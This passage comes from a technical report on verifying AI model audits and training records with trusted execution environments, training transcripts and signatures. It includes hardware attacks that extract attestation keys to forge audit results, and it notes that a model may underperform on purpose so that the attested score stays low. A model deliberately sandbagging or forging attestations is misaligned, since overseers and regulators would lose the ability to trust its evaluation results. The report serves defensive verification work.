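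The developer can also quantize its model inside a TEE, which signs the hashes of the original and the smaller version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then deploy the original and use an audit of the quantized version to approximate an audit of the original. Their own results support testing the version that customers will run. The 4-bit version of their test model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9 per cent. Part of the gap arose because the two versions could process different amounts of text at once.

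### Checking that the deployed model is the audited one

A customer can check that the deployed model is the audited one if the developer also runs it in a TEE. When that TEE starts, its program downloads the audit's attestation from the log and includes it in its own attestation, so the customer can see which audit result applies before sending any data. The developer then loads the model, and the program shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited model's.

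The customer encrypts a prompt with the TEE's public key. The answer comes with an attestation covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer itself and the audit result. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could give the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audited model produced it. Checking the attestation also protects developers from deploying the wrong version by mistake.

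If the developer uses ordinary servers instead, the customer has to trust its claim that the model is the audited one. Even with a TEE, the hash of the weights doesn't cover the instructions that a developer adds to each prompt or the filters it applies to answers. The developer should include these in the measured image or hash them separately. Otherwise, customers may be using the audited weights with instructions or filters that nobody tested.

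### Replayed attestations and old keys

The paper leaves out replay prevention and key rotation, though it acknowledges that real systems need both.

Suppose an attacker extracts a secret key from a TEE and keeps the attestation for the matching public key. Months later, the attacker replays the attestation to a developer. The signature and measurement still pass, so the developer encrypts its weights with the public key, and the attacker can decrypt them with the secret key. The fresh random value in Bicakci's list of checks prevents this.

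Readers of a published score can't supply the random value, because the evaluation is already over. In *PAL*M*, whoever requests the evaluation supplies it and later passes the evidence to them. They also need a trustworthy date, for example from the log entry. Otherwise, a developer could present a score as current even though the test has since been corrected.

In the paper's pseudocode, each TEE creates a new key and shuts down after one evaluation or one answer. Copying the model into the prototype's TEE took up to two minutes, so a real chat service would keep the TEE running and use the same key for many customers. Anyone who recorded the encrypted traffic and later obtained that key could read every prompt sent with it. Key rotation, which here means replacing the key every few hours and deleting the old one, would limit how many prompts one key could expose.

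### The cost of an attested evaluation

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its weights reduced to 4 bits. They ran it on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a summarisation test and a test of toxic replies. They compared this set-up with three that had no TEE.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
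|---|---|---|
| TEE with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores, no TEE | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, producing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the TEE and about eight minutes on the GPU. The TEE itself slowed the model by only a tenth compared with the same number of ordinary cores. It cost more than twice as much mainly because it needed a larger machine, with some cores reserved for the host.

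The paper's introduction and conclusion give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU. That figure matches the ratio for four cores without a TEE ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Both ratios are rough because the GPU ran the model at 16-bit precision.

Newer measurements suggest that running the model in a GPU's own TEE removes most of this slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 GPU lost 4 to 8 per cent of its throughput in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared performance with the protection on and off on a single machine with eight B200s, a later NVIDIA chip. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 per cent, while standard installations lost 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest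 in low figures, but they report the unfavourable results too.

The large losses arise mainly because the processor sends the GPU many small jobs over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each. In an artificial test with about 181 jobs per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When the software sent all the jobs as a single package, the ratio fell to 1.04.

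Asad and Grunseid also found high losses with long prompts and short answers. Multiple-choice tests often have both, so evaluators should measure their own workload before setting a budget. The study did not measure start-up or attestation time, and it did not test whether the protection works.

In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that the lack of support for multiple GPUs limited the size of model that a TEE could hold. Asad and Grunseid have since run a 229-billion-parameter model on four protected GPUs, with a slowdown of about 1.5 per cent. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to reject attested evaluations of large models that fit on one machine.

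These measurements all concern models that answer prompts. An agent under test also uses other machines and tools, which an attestation of the model's TEE doesn't cover. The evaluator would have to run those in TEEs too, or sign its own record of what they did.

### Recording what happens during training

An attestation made when a TEE starts identifies the program the TEE has loaded, but not the data that program later reads or the weights it produces. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExclaveFL* that an auditor with only this attestation would have to repeat the training to link the attestation to the finished model.

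ExclaveFL instead produces a signed record each time a program in the training process turns one set of data into another. It is designed for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. For example, hospitals might each train on their own patients' records and send only changes to the weights to a central organisation, which combines them, but any of the participants could cheat.

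Each record contains hashes of the inputs, the code and the outputs. The auditor links two records if an output of one has the same hash as an input of the other. Suppose every hospital has agreed to add random noise to its changes to the model to protect patients' privacy. If one hospital skips this step, the auditor will find a link directly from its training to the combined model. If someone alters the changes on the way, the hashes won't match and the link will be missing. A link will also be missing if someone withholds a record.

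The auditor doesn't need to see the data for any of this. Each dataset's hash shows whether a hospital changed the data between rounds, and an earlier record can show that the hospital ran an agreed filter before training. The method can't detect data poisoned before training began unless the filter catches it.

ExclaveFL also relies less on secrecy than most TEE systems. Typically, the hardware certifies once a key that the program keeps in the TEE's memory, and other parties then trust every message authenticated with that key. An attacker who manages to read the memory can use the key to send false messages. In ExclaveFL, a separate security processor signs every record, so the program has no key to steal. The records stay reliable even if the machine's owner can read everything in memory, as long as the owner can't change it or physically extract the security processor's key.

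AMD, which makes the chips, would have to change its firmware to put this into practice. Guo and colleagues imitated the change with software on the main processor, which gives slightly weaker protection. Four participants, each with one H100, trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Throughput fell by just under 10 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for an ordinary TEE. The largest drop for any model was 11 per cent.

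Checking the records takes little compute. An auditor's computer took 19 seconds to verify and link artificial records for 100 participants over 1,000 rounds. However, the experiments used models far smaller than those of frontier developers.

### PAL*M and datasets too large for memory

*PAL*M*, from the University of Waterloo and two other universities, applies runtime records to language models and includes the GPU's own attestation as evidence. The method, called property attestation, lets a verifier confirm a stated relationship, for example that model B was made by fine-tuning model A on dataset D, without having to see the models or the dataset. The hardware signs the name of the operation, the requester's random value and the hashes of the inputs and outputs. As in Laminator, someone the verifier trusts has to vouch for the dataset's hash.

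Large datasets make this difficult because they don't fit in the TEE's protected memory. If the program hashed the dataset on disk before training, the host could alter a record just before the program read it again. So the program has to hash each record when training uses it. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order.

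PAL*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. For one complete pass through a dataset of *n* records, it computes

MSH(*D*) = h(*d*₁, 1) × h(*d*₂, 2) × … × h(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*,

where h turns each record and its position number into a large number, and *q* is a 2,048-bit prime. "Mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *q*.

For example, suppose three records have the values 7, 11 and 5, and *q* is 101. Their product is 385 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by *q*. If the host replaces the third record with one whose value is 6, the remainder becomes 58. Including the position number also exposes a host that delivers record 9 when the program asked for record 4.

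The prototype used an H100 and Intel's TDX, a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine. The table compares tasks that read datasets from disk, with and without PAL*M's measurements. Both versions ran inside the TEE, so the increases exclude the TEE's own overhead.

| Task | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 5.9% |
| Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
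| Quantize Llama-3.1-8B (no dataset) | 774 seconds | 813 seconds | 5.1% |
| Test Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 12.6% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts (no dataset) | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 12.8% |
| Calculate statistics for a dataset of books | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |

The paper reports lower percentages because it gives the extra time as a share of the new total. For example, it gives 42.5 per cent for the book statistics. Even on that basis, the MMLU test and the chat session slightly exceed the "<11%" that the abstract gives for common operations.

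Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the task, so the relative overhead is largest when the program does little else with the record. The high overhead for dataset statistics may be acceptable, because the developer needs to attest them only once per dataset. Attesting every short answer separately would be wasteful, since hashing the 15 GB Llama model took longer than answering a few questions.

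PAL*M hasn't been shown to work across many machines, which is its main limitation for frontier training. The paper suggests that each machine could attest its share of the data, but leaves proofs of distributed training to future work.

### A training platform that signs its own records

A platform can produce a training record without special hardware. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Ghent University that trains models for its users and signs a record of each job. Users submit a model, a dataset and settings, but can't run their own code. The platform follows a fixed procedure, hashes the inputs and outputs, and puts them in a signed list called an AI bill of materials.

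Producing this record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Verifiers have to trust the platform's operator and the security of the single key that signs every record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

The restrictions on users make the record trustworthy but also make the platform unsuitable for frontier training. It supports only certain small jobs in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, while frontier developers constantly change their training code. A developer could build a similar platform for its own staff. The platform's records would help guard against a dishonest employee, but they would give customers little protection if the developer itself were dishonest.

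### Training transcripts

A verifier who doesn't want to rely on the chip maker or a platform can repeat part of the training. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the data in the order used, the code, the settings, the random seeds and regular checkpoints. It first publishes hashes of the checkpoints so that it can't change the checkpoints later. The verifier then picks segments at random, trains from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint.

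Suppose a transcript has *N* segments, *f* of them are false and the verifier checks *k*. The chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − C(*N* − *f*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 10 segments in 1,000 are false, checking 50 gives about a 40 per cent chance of catching one. The verifier would have to check 258 segments for a 95 per cent chance. For a three-month run, that means about 23 days on a cluster of the same size. If only one segment is false, checking 50 gives just a 5 per cent chance, and one segment may be enough to hide some harmful training data.

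Storing checkpoints is another burden. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might take up 12 terabytes, if each parameter needs 12 bytes for its weight and the training program's running averages. A thousand checkpoints would then take up 12 petabytes.

Repeating a training run rarely gives identical weights, so the verifier has to accept small differences. A dishonest developer may be able to hide a change within that margin.

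The verifier also needs the developer's data and weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider partial re-running as a way for governments to check each other's declared computing work. Re-running would require a data centre that every party trusts not to leak the material, which they call "a tall order". The verifier could run the check in a TEE instead, but would then rely on the chip maker again.

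Transcripts are therefore most practical for small models and short fine-tuning runs. For a frontier run, a few random checks could supplement hardware attestations, because someone who extracted a chip's attestation key would still have to produce checkpoints that pass them.

### Who signs an evaluation or training claim

| Signer | What the signature adds | What the verifier still has to trust |
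|---|---|---|
| Developer | Someone to hold responsible for a false claim | The developer's honesty and the security of its key |
| Outside evaluator | A result from someone who did not build the model | The evaluator's independence, and that the developer supplied the right model |
| Training platform | A record that the platform's users could not write themselves | The platform's operator and key |
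| Hardware | A link between the program, its inputs and the result | The chip maker, the attestation key's protection and whoever approved the program |

An important safety claim should have both a hardware attestation and an outside evaluator's signature. The attestation can show that a particular model scored 12 per cent on a particular test, but a person has to judge whether the test was suitable and whether 12 per cent is low enough for release. The evaluator can record that judgement in a separate signed statement that includes the attestation's hash.

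### Pilots and legal requirements

Some frontier developers and government evaluators have begun to experiment with the technology. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes a pilot it ran with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They used H100 TEEs to test a model on biology data hosted by AISI. Anthropic provided an open-source model as a stand-in, so none of its own weights were at risk.

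OpenMined has also announced what it calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A double-blind evaluation is meant to keep the model secret from the evaluator and the tests secret from the developer. It helps outsiders verify the score only if someone also publishes a signed result.

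AISI publishes evaluation findings on its website. We have not yet checked whether AISI, any other government institute or any frontier developer also issues signed or attested results, or whether audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 require them.

A law requiring an audit would not necessarily produce an attested result, because a written report might satisfy it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give regulators information about training on request, as Guo and colleagues note. To check this information itself, a regulator would have to specify which hashes a record must contain, which TEEs it accepts and who approves the test programs.

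### What an attested score leaves open

An attested score can be accurate but misleading. The Llama model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU when answers that the scoring program couldn't read were counted as wrong, and 57.4 per cent when they were left out. A TEE could correctly attest either score, but the lower one partly measures how well the model follows formatting instructions.

Attestation can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing, and tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to design than multiple-choice tests. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluations was still in its early stages, and that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even with secure hardware.

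A score also depends on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get the best performance from a model. In the Cambridge tests, the 16-bit Llama model scored 58.9 per cent on MMLU with no examples in the prompt, compared with a published score of 66.7 per cent with five examples. The paper attributes the gap to prompting. A developer that wants to show its model is not dangerous has a reason to accept the weaker method, so an outside evaluator should choose the prompts and tools.

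The model itself may also perform badly on purpose. *Attestable Audits* mentions this problem, but its protocol offers no defence, and the TEE would correctly attest the low score.

A model that saw the test questions and answers in training can score higher than it should. Encrypting the test set keeps it secret during the evaluation, but doesn't help if the questions are already public, as MMLU's are. A hash of the training data doesn't show whether the data includes the questions. A program in a TEE could search the data for them and attest how many it found, without revealing the data or the questions, though it would probably miss reworded questions.

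Finally, a developer can run a test several times and publish only the score it prefers. In the Cambridge experiments, the same 4-bit model scored 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent on MMLU on three processor set-ups. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to randomness in how the model chooses its words. Each score could have had a valid attestation, and a reader shown only the highest would not know about the other runs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that each of their records proves only that the computation happened at least once.

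The auditor can prevent selective publication if it keeps the test data secret. Each new TEE then needs its own encrypted copy from the auditor, so the developer can't run the test alone. The auditor can agree with the developer in advance how many runs there will be, number each one and publish every result. If the test is public, the developer can run it on its own machines first and start the attested run only once it expects a good score.

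## Protecting the keys inside attestation hardware

Anyone who copies an attestation key out of a chip can sign a report for an evaluation that never took place. An auditor can also lose control of a secret test set by unknowingly encrypting the questions for an ordinary computer that only appears to be a TEE. Chip makers designed these keys to stay inside the machine, but in October 2025 researchers extracted one from an up-to-date Intel server with inexpensive equipment.

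### The chain of keys in a CPU and a GPU

A large model in a TEE usually runs on two protected chips. The CPU runs the operating system and the test program, and the GPU does most of the arithmetic. Each chip produces its own report. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe the chain for Intel's TDX:

1. A program in the protected virtual machine asks the processor for a report. The report contains measurements of the virtual machine and a field that the program can fill in, for example with the verifier's random value.
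2. The quoting enclave, a small Intel program in its own TEE, checks the report and signs it with an attestation key that it generated. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
3. Another Intel enclave derives a device key from a secret in the processor and the machine's current security version. It uses the device key to certify the attestation key.
4. Intel issues a certificate for the device key, which leads back to Intel's own root certificate.
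5. The verifier follows the chain from the quote to Intel's root. It checks that the machine has Intel's current security fixes, a status Intel labels "UpToDate", and compares the measurements with the ones it expects.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter chain in NVIDIA GPUs. Each GPU has a built-in identity key that NVIDIA vouches for. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from measurements of its own hardware and certifies that key with the identity key. It then signs a report that includes the verifier's random value. The verifier asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain, downloads the expected measurements for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.

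### Why the GPU's guarantee depends on the CPU's

NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a CPU that has its own TEE. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" of the pair. The program in the protected virtual machine sends the GPU a random value and checks the report the GPU returns. The CPU and GPU also agree on a key to encrypt everything that passes between them.

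A remote customer can't observe any of this. The GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running in confidential mode, but *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) notes that the report doesn't identify the virtual machine using that chip. The customer relies on the CPU's attestation to show that the right program is running and has checked the GPU attached to its own machine. Someone who can forge that attestation can skip the check and pass on a genuine report from a GPU in another building.

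*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU's report in the field of the Intel quote that the program can fill in, which ties the two together. This prevents someone from combining genuine reports from different machines after the CPU has signed. It doesn't help once an attacker has an Intel key, because the attacker can forge a quote that contains a GPU report from another machine.

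### What TEE.fail established

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the device key from an Intel server with "UpToDate" status. They needed physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. With the device key, they could certify their own attestation keys and use any computer to sign a TDX report with any contents. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they forged a quote with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

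They then tested dstack, a tool for running applications in TDX with NVIDIA GPUs. Without extracting a key from the GPU, they presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own and ran a chatbot interface that passed NVIDIA's attestation despite having no TEE protection. A dishonest developer could use the same weakness to publish an "attested" safety score from a program it had altered.

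The encryption of the server's main memory failed because the same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who can observe the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Intel's older TEE for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but covered far less memory. Chuang and colleagues give 512 megabytes for the older design and 1 terabyte for the server version.

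They also attacked AMD's latest server chips, which use a TEE called SEV-SNP. They extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. That is serious for anyone who keeps secrets in such a machine, but it is narrower than the Intel result, where they obtained the key used to sign the attestations themselves.

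Two related attacks appeared in September 2025. Both targeted SGX, an Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, found in newer servers |
| Attacker's method | Observing encrypted memory traffic | Redirecting memory addresses | Observing encrypted memory traffic |
| Result on Intel machines | Attestation keys for SGX | Access to read and change memory that SGX protects | Device keys that certify both SGX and TDX reports |

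Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the newer attack of that name, describes WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeon servers. The TEE.fail attack works on the fourth and fifth generations and on Xeon 6. It also reaches TDX, which NVIDIA's confidential GPUs can use as their trust anchor, so it matters far more for AI.

### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD both replied that their TEEs were never meant to withstand this kind of attack. In response to the September attacks, Intel said that it had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and would not assign an official vulnerability number. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

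Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption on existing chips with an update. Stronger encryption in future chips would be expensive, according to a statement that Goodin quotes. Intel offers an optional integrity mode on its newer servers, which helps against attacks that redirect memory addresses, as Battering RAM does. The mode is unlikely to stop TEE.fail, where the attacker only needs to read the memory traffic.

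NVIDIA replied that physical controls and "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX" reduce the risk to its GPUs. This answer is weak because the researchers had passed NVIDIA's attestation by forging TDX reports.

The exclusion of physical attacks is documented, but a buyer could easily miss it. Goodin found that NVIDIA had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Anthropic had described a TEE as including protections against physical attacks, and Goodin counted more than a dozen other organisations with similarly confusing or false assurances.

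### A customer who trusts the data centre

Asad, McClurg and Andrade build their system for customers like a hospital that rents protected machines from a large cloud company and wants to keep its patients' data from that company's staff. They assume the company won't tamper with the hardware, but they don't trust the hypervisor it runs on the same machines.

This distinction is reasonable because a dishonest administrator could attack the software remotely, perhaps for many customers at once. A physical attack requires someone to bring equipment past the guards and open the right server, and colleagues may notice. Rezabek and colleagues add that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain from an attack.

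The manufacturers' reply is therefore acceptable for the hospital if the machine is in that company's data centre, but an ordinary Intel or AMD attestation doesn't show where the machine is. The hospital also remains exposed if a government orders the cloud company to attack its own machines. Goodin reports that it is unclear whether governments can give such an order.

### A regulator checking a developer's own machines

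Suppose a regulator asks for an attested safety test, and the developer runs it in its own data centre. The developer employs the guards and can work on a server for as long as it likes. Equipment costing $1,000 is a tiny expense compared with a frontier training run. Manufacturers leave physical security to the machine's owner, so the regulator in effect has to trust the company it is checking.

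If the developer can forge attestations, an attestation adds little to the developer's own signature. It still offers some protection against a dishonest employee who has no access to the hardware. The regulator should also be wary of sending a secret test set into the developer's TEE, because the developer could read the questions.

Some published systems for attesting AI models don't claim to defend against a developer like this. *PAL\*M* excludes attacks on the memory bus and physically swapped GPUs. Schambach and colleagues' threat model includes attackers who probe memory but excludes side channels, which are indirect clues such as repeated encrypted values. It's therefore unclear whether their model covers TEE.fail, which probes memory and relies on a side channel.

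Several blockchain networks have already faced the regulator's problem, because they used TEEs to let strangers run machines for the network without having to be trusted. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already required more than a valid attestation to admit a machine or added such a requirement. The paper's author works at a company that builds such a network.

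Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and each could certify a key that had never been inside a real chip. A foreign government checking an American developer would also have to trust that the US government hadn't asked one of them to do so.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Even the hospital can't rely entirely on the data centre's guards, because software attacks on TEEs have continued in 2026. AMD designed SEV-SNP so that flawed old firmware could not forge reports for a newer version. Each chip has a secret root seed, *s*₂₅₅, and its start-up code repeatedly computes

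*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ),

where H is a hash function. In simplified form, firmware at security version *v* receives only *s*ᵥ, and its attestation key depends on that value. Firmware at version 3 can compute *s*₂ but not *s*₄, because nobody can run the hash function backwards.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted *s*₂₅₅ itself from Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. The attacker needs control of the server's software and the ability to replace its stored firmware, which an operator can do through remote management tools. AMD acknowledged the initial vulnerability they exploited and issued a security brief about it.

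Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan chips. Updating the firmware can't restore trust in a chip whose seed has leaked, so verifiers have to stop accepting that chip. ExclaveFL relies on AMD's security processor to sign its training records, so an operator running it on a Milan chip could forge those records with software.

Google reviewed TDX with Intel's help and published the results as *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). The reviewers found one vulnerability that let the hypervisor take complete control of a protected virtual machine, and four that could leak confidential memory from Intel's TDX software. Flaws like these are easier to deal with than TEE.fail, because Intel can patch its software and a verifier can reject quotes from older versions.

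### Accepting only listed machines

Each processor with a TEE has a unique identifier, so a verifier can accept attestations only from machines on a list. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simple version, in which the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each processor's identifier. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the certificate. On TDX, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

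The verifier's list of processor identifiers works even against someone who has stolen a key. Intel's certificate ties each device key to the processor it came from, so a report forged with a key from an attacker's own server carries that server's identifier, which isn't on the list.

AMD and Intel offer related tools. AMD can give a registered cloud company special attestation keys that identify its machines. Intel lets anyone who owns its processors sign an endorsement for them, and Sakurai reports that Intel now ships this feature with its attestation software. Neither tool covers the other company's chips. Sakurai's design also supports Arm's TEE, but he could test the Arm support only on emulated hardware.

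Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the listed machines. The defence therefore suits the hospital, but a dishonest developer could list a server whose key it had already extracted. A regulator would have to keep its own list and inspect each machine before adding it. For Intel machines, it could also watch the owner perform a factory reset, which changes the identifier used in Intel's endorsements. A key stolen before the reset would no longer match the list.

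### Verifying the location

A cloud company can also sign evidence that a machine is in its data centre. Rezabek and colleagues do this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what software a computer has loaded. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the verifier checks that the TPM's measurements match those in the Intel quote. If they match, the protected virtual machine should be running on hardware in the cloud company's data centre.

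They built a prototype on Google Cloud. Sakurai objects that TPMs have their own vulnerabilities and that a signed TPM report takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds. The delay is negligible for a safety test that runs for hours, but the additional vulnerabilities are a real drawback.

Some cloud companies already provide a statement of this kind. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that attestations from Amazon and Microsoft identify the company's own cloud, but Google's standard TDX machines had no signature that did this. The paper's author could run Google's published firmware at home and get an attestation that looked like one from Google's data centre.

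Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which Schnabl and colleagues used for their attested evaluations, isolate programs without encrypting their memory. They don't protect against an Amazon employee with physical access, and the verifier trusts Amazon alone. For a regulator, they may still be better than a TEE in the developer's building, because the developer can't open Amazon's servers.

Regulators could therefore require developers to run important evaluations on hardware that belongs to a third party. A developer that also sells cloud services would have to use a competitor's data centre, and some developers will refuse to send their weights there. A foreign government would also want a data centre outside the control of the developer's own government.

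The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, offers an alternative for owners who don't use a large cloud company. Its members visit machines and confirm who controls them. Inspecting machines this way takes too much work for a training cluster with thousands of processors, but a regulator could do it for the few servers an evaluation needs.

### Physical access control and tamper evidence

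Large data centres already have guards, cameras and biometric locks. For machines that a developer owns, a regulator could add its own cameras and put tamper-evident seals on the servers. No source describes such an arrangement for AI evaluations, so this is the report's own analysis.

The seals have to be in place before the developer can open the machine. As Goodin explains, an attacker who has extracted a key can remove the equipment and keep using the key, so an inspector who later opens the server may find nothing wrong. The regulator would need to watch the machine from delivery, or at least from a witnessed reset.

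Repairs are another weakness. Replacing a faulty memory module means opening the server at the place where an attacker would install equipment, so an inspector would have to attend every repair. That is practical for one evaluation server in a locked cage but expensive for a training cluster.

Seals and lists work best together, because without a list, the developer can leave the sealed server alone and forge reports with a key from an identical machine elsewhere.

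### Requiring attestations from several vendors

A verifier can also ask for the same evaluation to be run on TEEs from different manufacturers and accept the result only if the runs agree. Schnabl and colleagues note in *Attestable Audits* that an attacker then has to break every TEE to forge the result, but only the weakest one to steal the weights or the test questions.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking one vendor's TEE and a 20 per cent chance of breaking another's, and that the two breaks are independent. Breaking a TEE lets the attacker forge its reports and read its secrets.

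| Arrangement | Chance of a forged result | Chance of stolen secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger TEE alone | 10% | 10% |
| Both TEEs, with matching results | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% | 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28% |

Real TEEs are less independent than this. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD because both use the same kind of memory encryption, and a developer that can open an Intel server can open an AMD one too. The two machines may also contain the same model of NVIDIA GPU. A single machine with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU does not provide two independent attestations, because forging the Intel attestation was enough to get past the NVIDIA one.

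The verifier also has to decide how closely scores must match. The same model can score differently on different processors, as it did in the Cambridge tests, so a verifier that required identical scores would reject honest results. But allowing a margin lets a dishonest developer adjust the score within that margin.

Using several vendors makes most sense when there are no secrets to steal, such as when a regulator runs a public benchmark on a model with published weights. When the weights or questions are secret, a single TEE on listed hardware in a third party's data centre is usually better.

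## Verifying signatures and monitoring for misuse

A signature or attestation protects customers only if their software checks it and refuses the model when the check fails. The developer also needs to check what its own signer has signed, in case nobody approved some of it.

### The verifier's checks

Suppose a hospital wants to install Assistant 5 on its own machines. The developer has signed the model's manifest, and an outside tester has signed a statement of its refusal rate. The hospital's software should make six checks:

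| Check | The hospital's rule | What could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The certificate names the developer and leads back to a trust anchor the hospital has chosen | An altered model signed by a stranger |
| Purpose | The developer's release key signed the manifest | An unfinished version signed with the training key |
| Time | A trusted timestamp or log entry falls within the certificate's dates | A file that a thief signed with a retired key |
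| Hashes | Every file the software will load matches the manifest, and there are no extra files | Altered weights next to a genuine manifest |
| Claim | The tester's statement contains this model's hash and a refusal rate of at least 95 per cent | A good score for another model, or a bad score for this one |
| Revocation | The developer and tester have not withdrawn the key, certificate or statement | A model that the developer no longer stands behind |

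The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signer's identity against the organisation's policy first, then the integrity of the files, and then any other claims. This order saves time because checking a certificate takes a fraction of a second, while hashing a very large model can take minutes.

The policy can include rules unrelated to the signature. The coalition gives the example of banning models in pickle, a file format that can run code when a program opens it.

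The policy should also specify what the software does when it can't check whether a certificate is still valid. Web browsers often proceed anyway, and *CTng* (Kong, 2026) notes that they routinely accept revoked certificates as a result. The hospital could keep a copy of the revocation list and refuse to install new models once the copy is more than a day old.

### Why any valid signature is not enough

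A verifier that accepted any valid signature, regardless of who made it, would offer almost no protection. Sigstore issues certificates to anyone who can log in with a supported account, so an attacker could alter Assistant 5 and sign it under their own name. The certificate would be genuine, the hashes would match and the signature would appear in a transparency log, so only a check of the signer's identity would fail.

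SLSA recommends that customers also specify the build platform they expect. This check exposes packages built outside the usual pipeline, but not an attack from inside it like the one on TanStack. The developer is usually better placed than its customers to notice that its own pipeline has signed something it shouldn't have.

Few organisations can check every record behind a model and its dependencies. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier do the full check once and sign a short summary, which everyone else checks instead. The hospital's security team could do this for Assistant 5, and the hospital's servers would load only models with the team's signed summary. The summary should include the model's hash, along with the policy version and the date in case the team later tightens the policy. A thief with the team's key could get any model accepted, so that key needs as much protection as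 a release key.

### Checking on download and again before loading

The coalition recommends checking a model immediately after download and again just before loading it into memory. The first check protects against a malicious hub, but not against someone who later alters the files in the hospital's own storage. The developer may also revoke a signature between a download in March and an installation in June.

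For the second check, the software should hash the same bytes that it loads. If it hashes the files and then reads them again, someone with access to the storage could swap them between the two reads.

The coalition also wants model hubs to check uploads and reject those with invalid signatures or with files that the manifest doesn't list. It concedes that this adds little for customers who check models themselves. The hub's checks would help customers who don't, as long as the hub is honest.

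### How a transparency log works

A transparency log lets developers find signatures made in their name. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the log for the Go programming language, which holds the hash of every published module. An attacker who publishes a malicious module can't hide its entry, and outsiders can detect any later attempt to change it.

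Monitoring the log for misuse works only if verifiers demand proof that a signature is in it. Someone with a stolen key can sign a file without logging the signature. A verifier that requires proof of logging will reject the file, but other verifiers may accept it. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* therefore slightly overstates the protection when it describes Rekor, Sigstore's log, as ensuring that nobody can produce a signature and then hide it.

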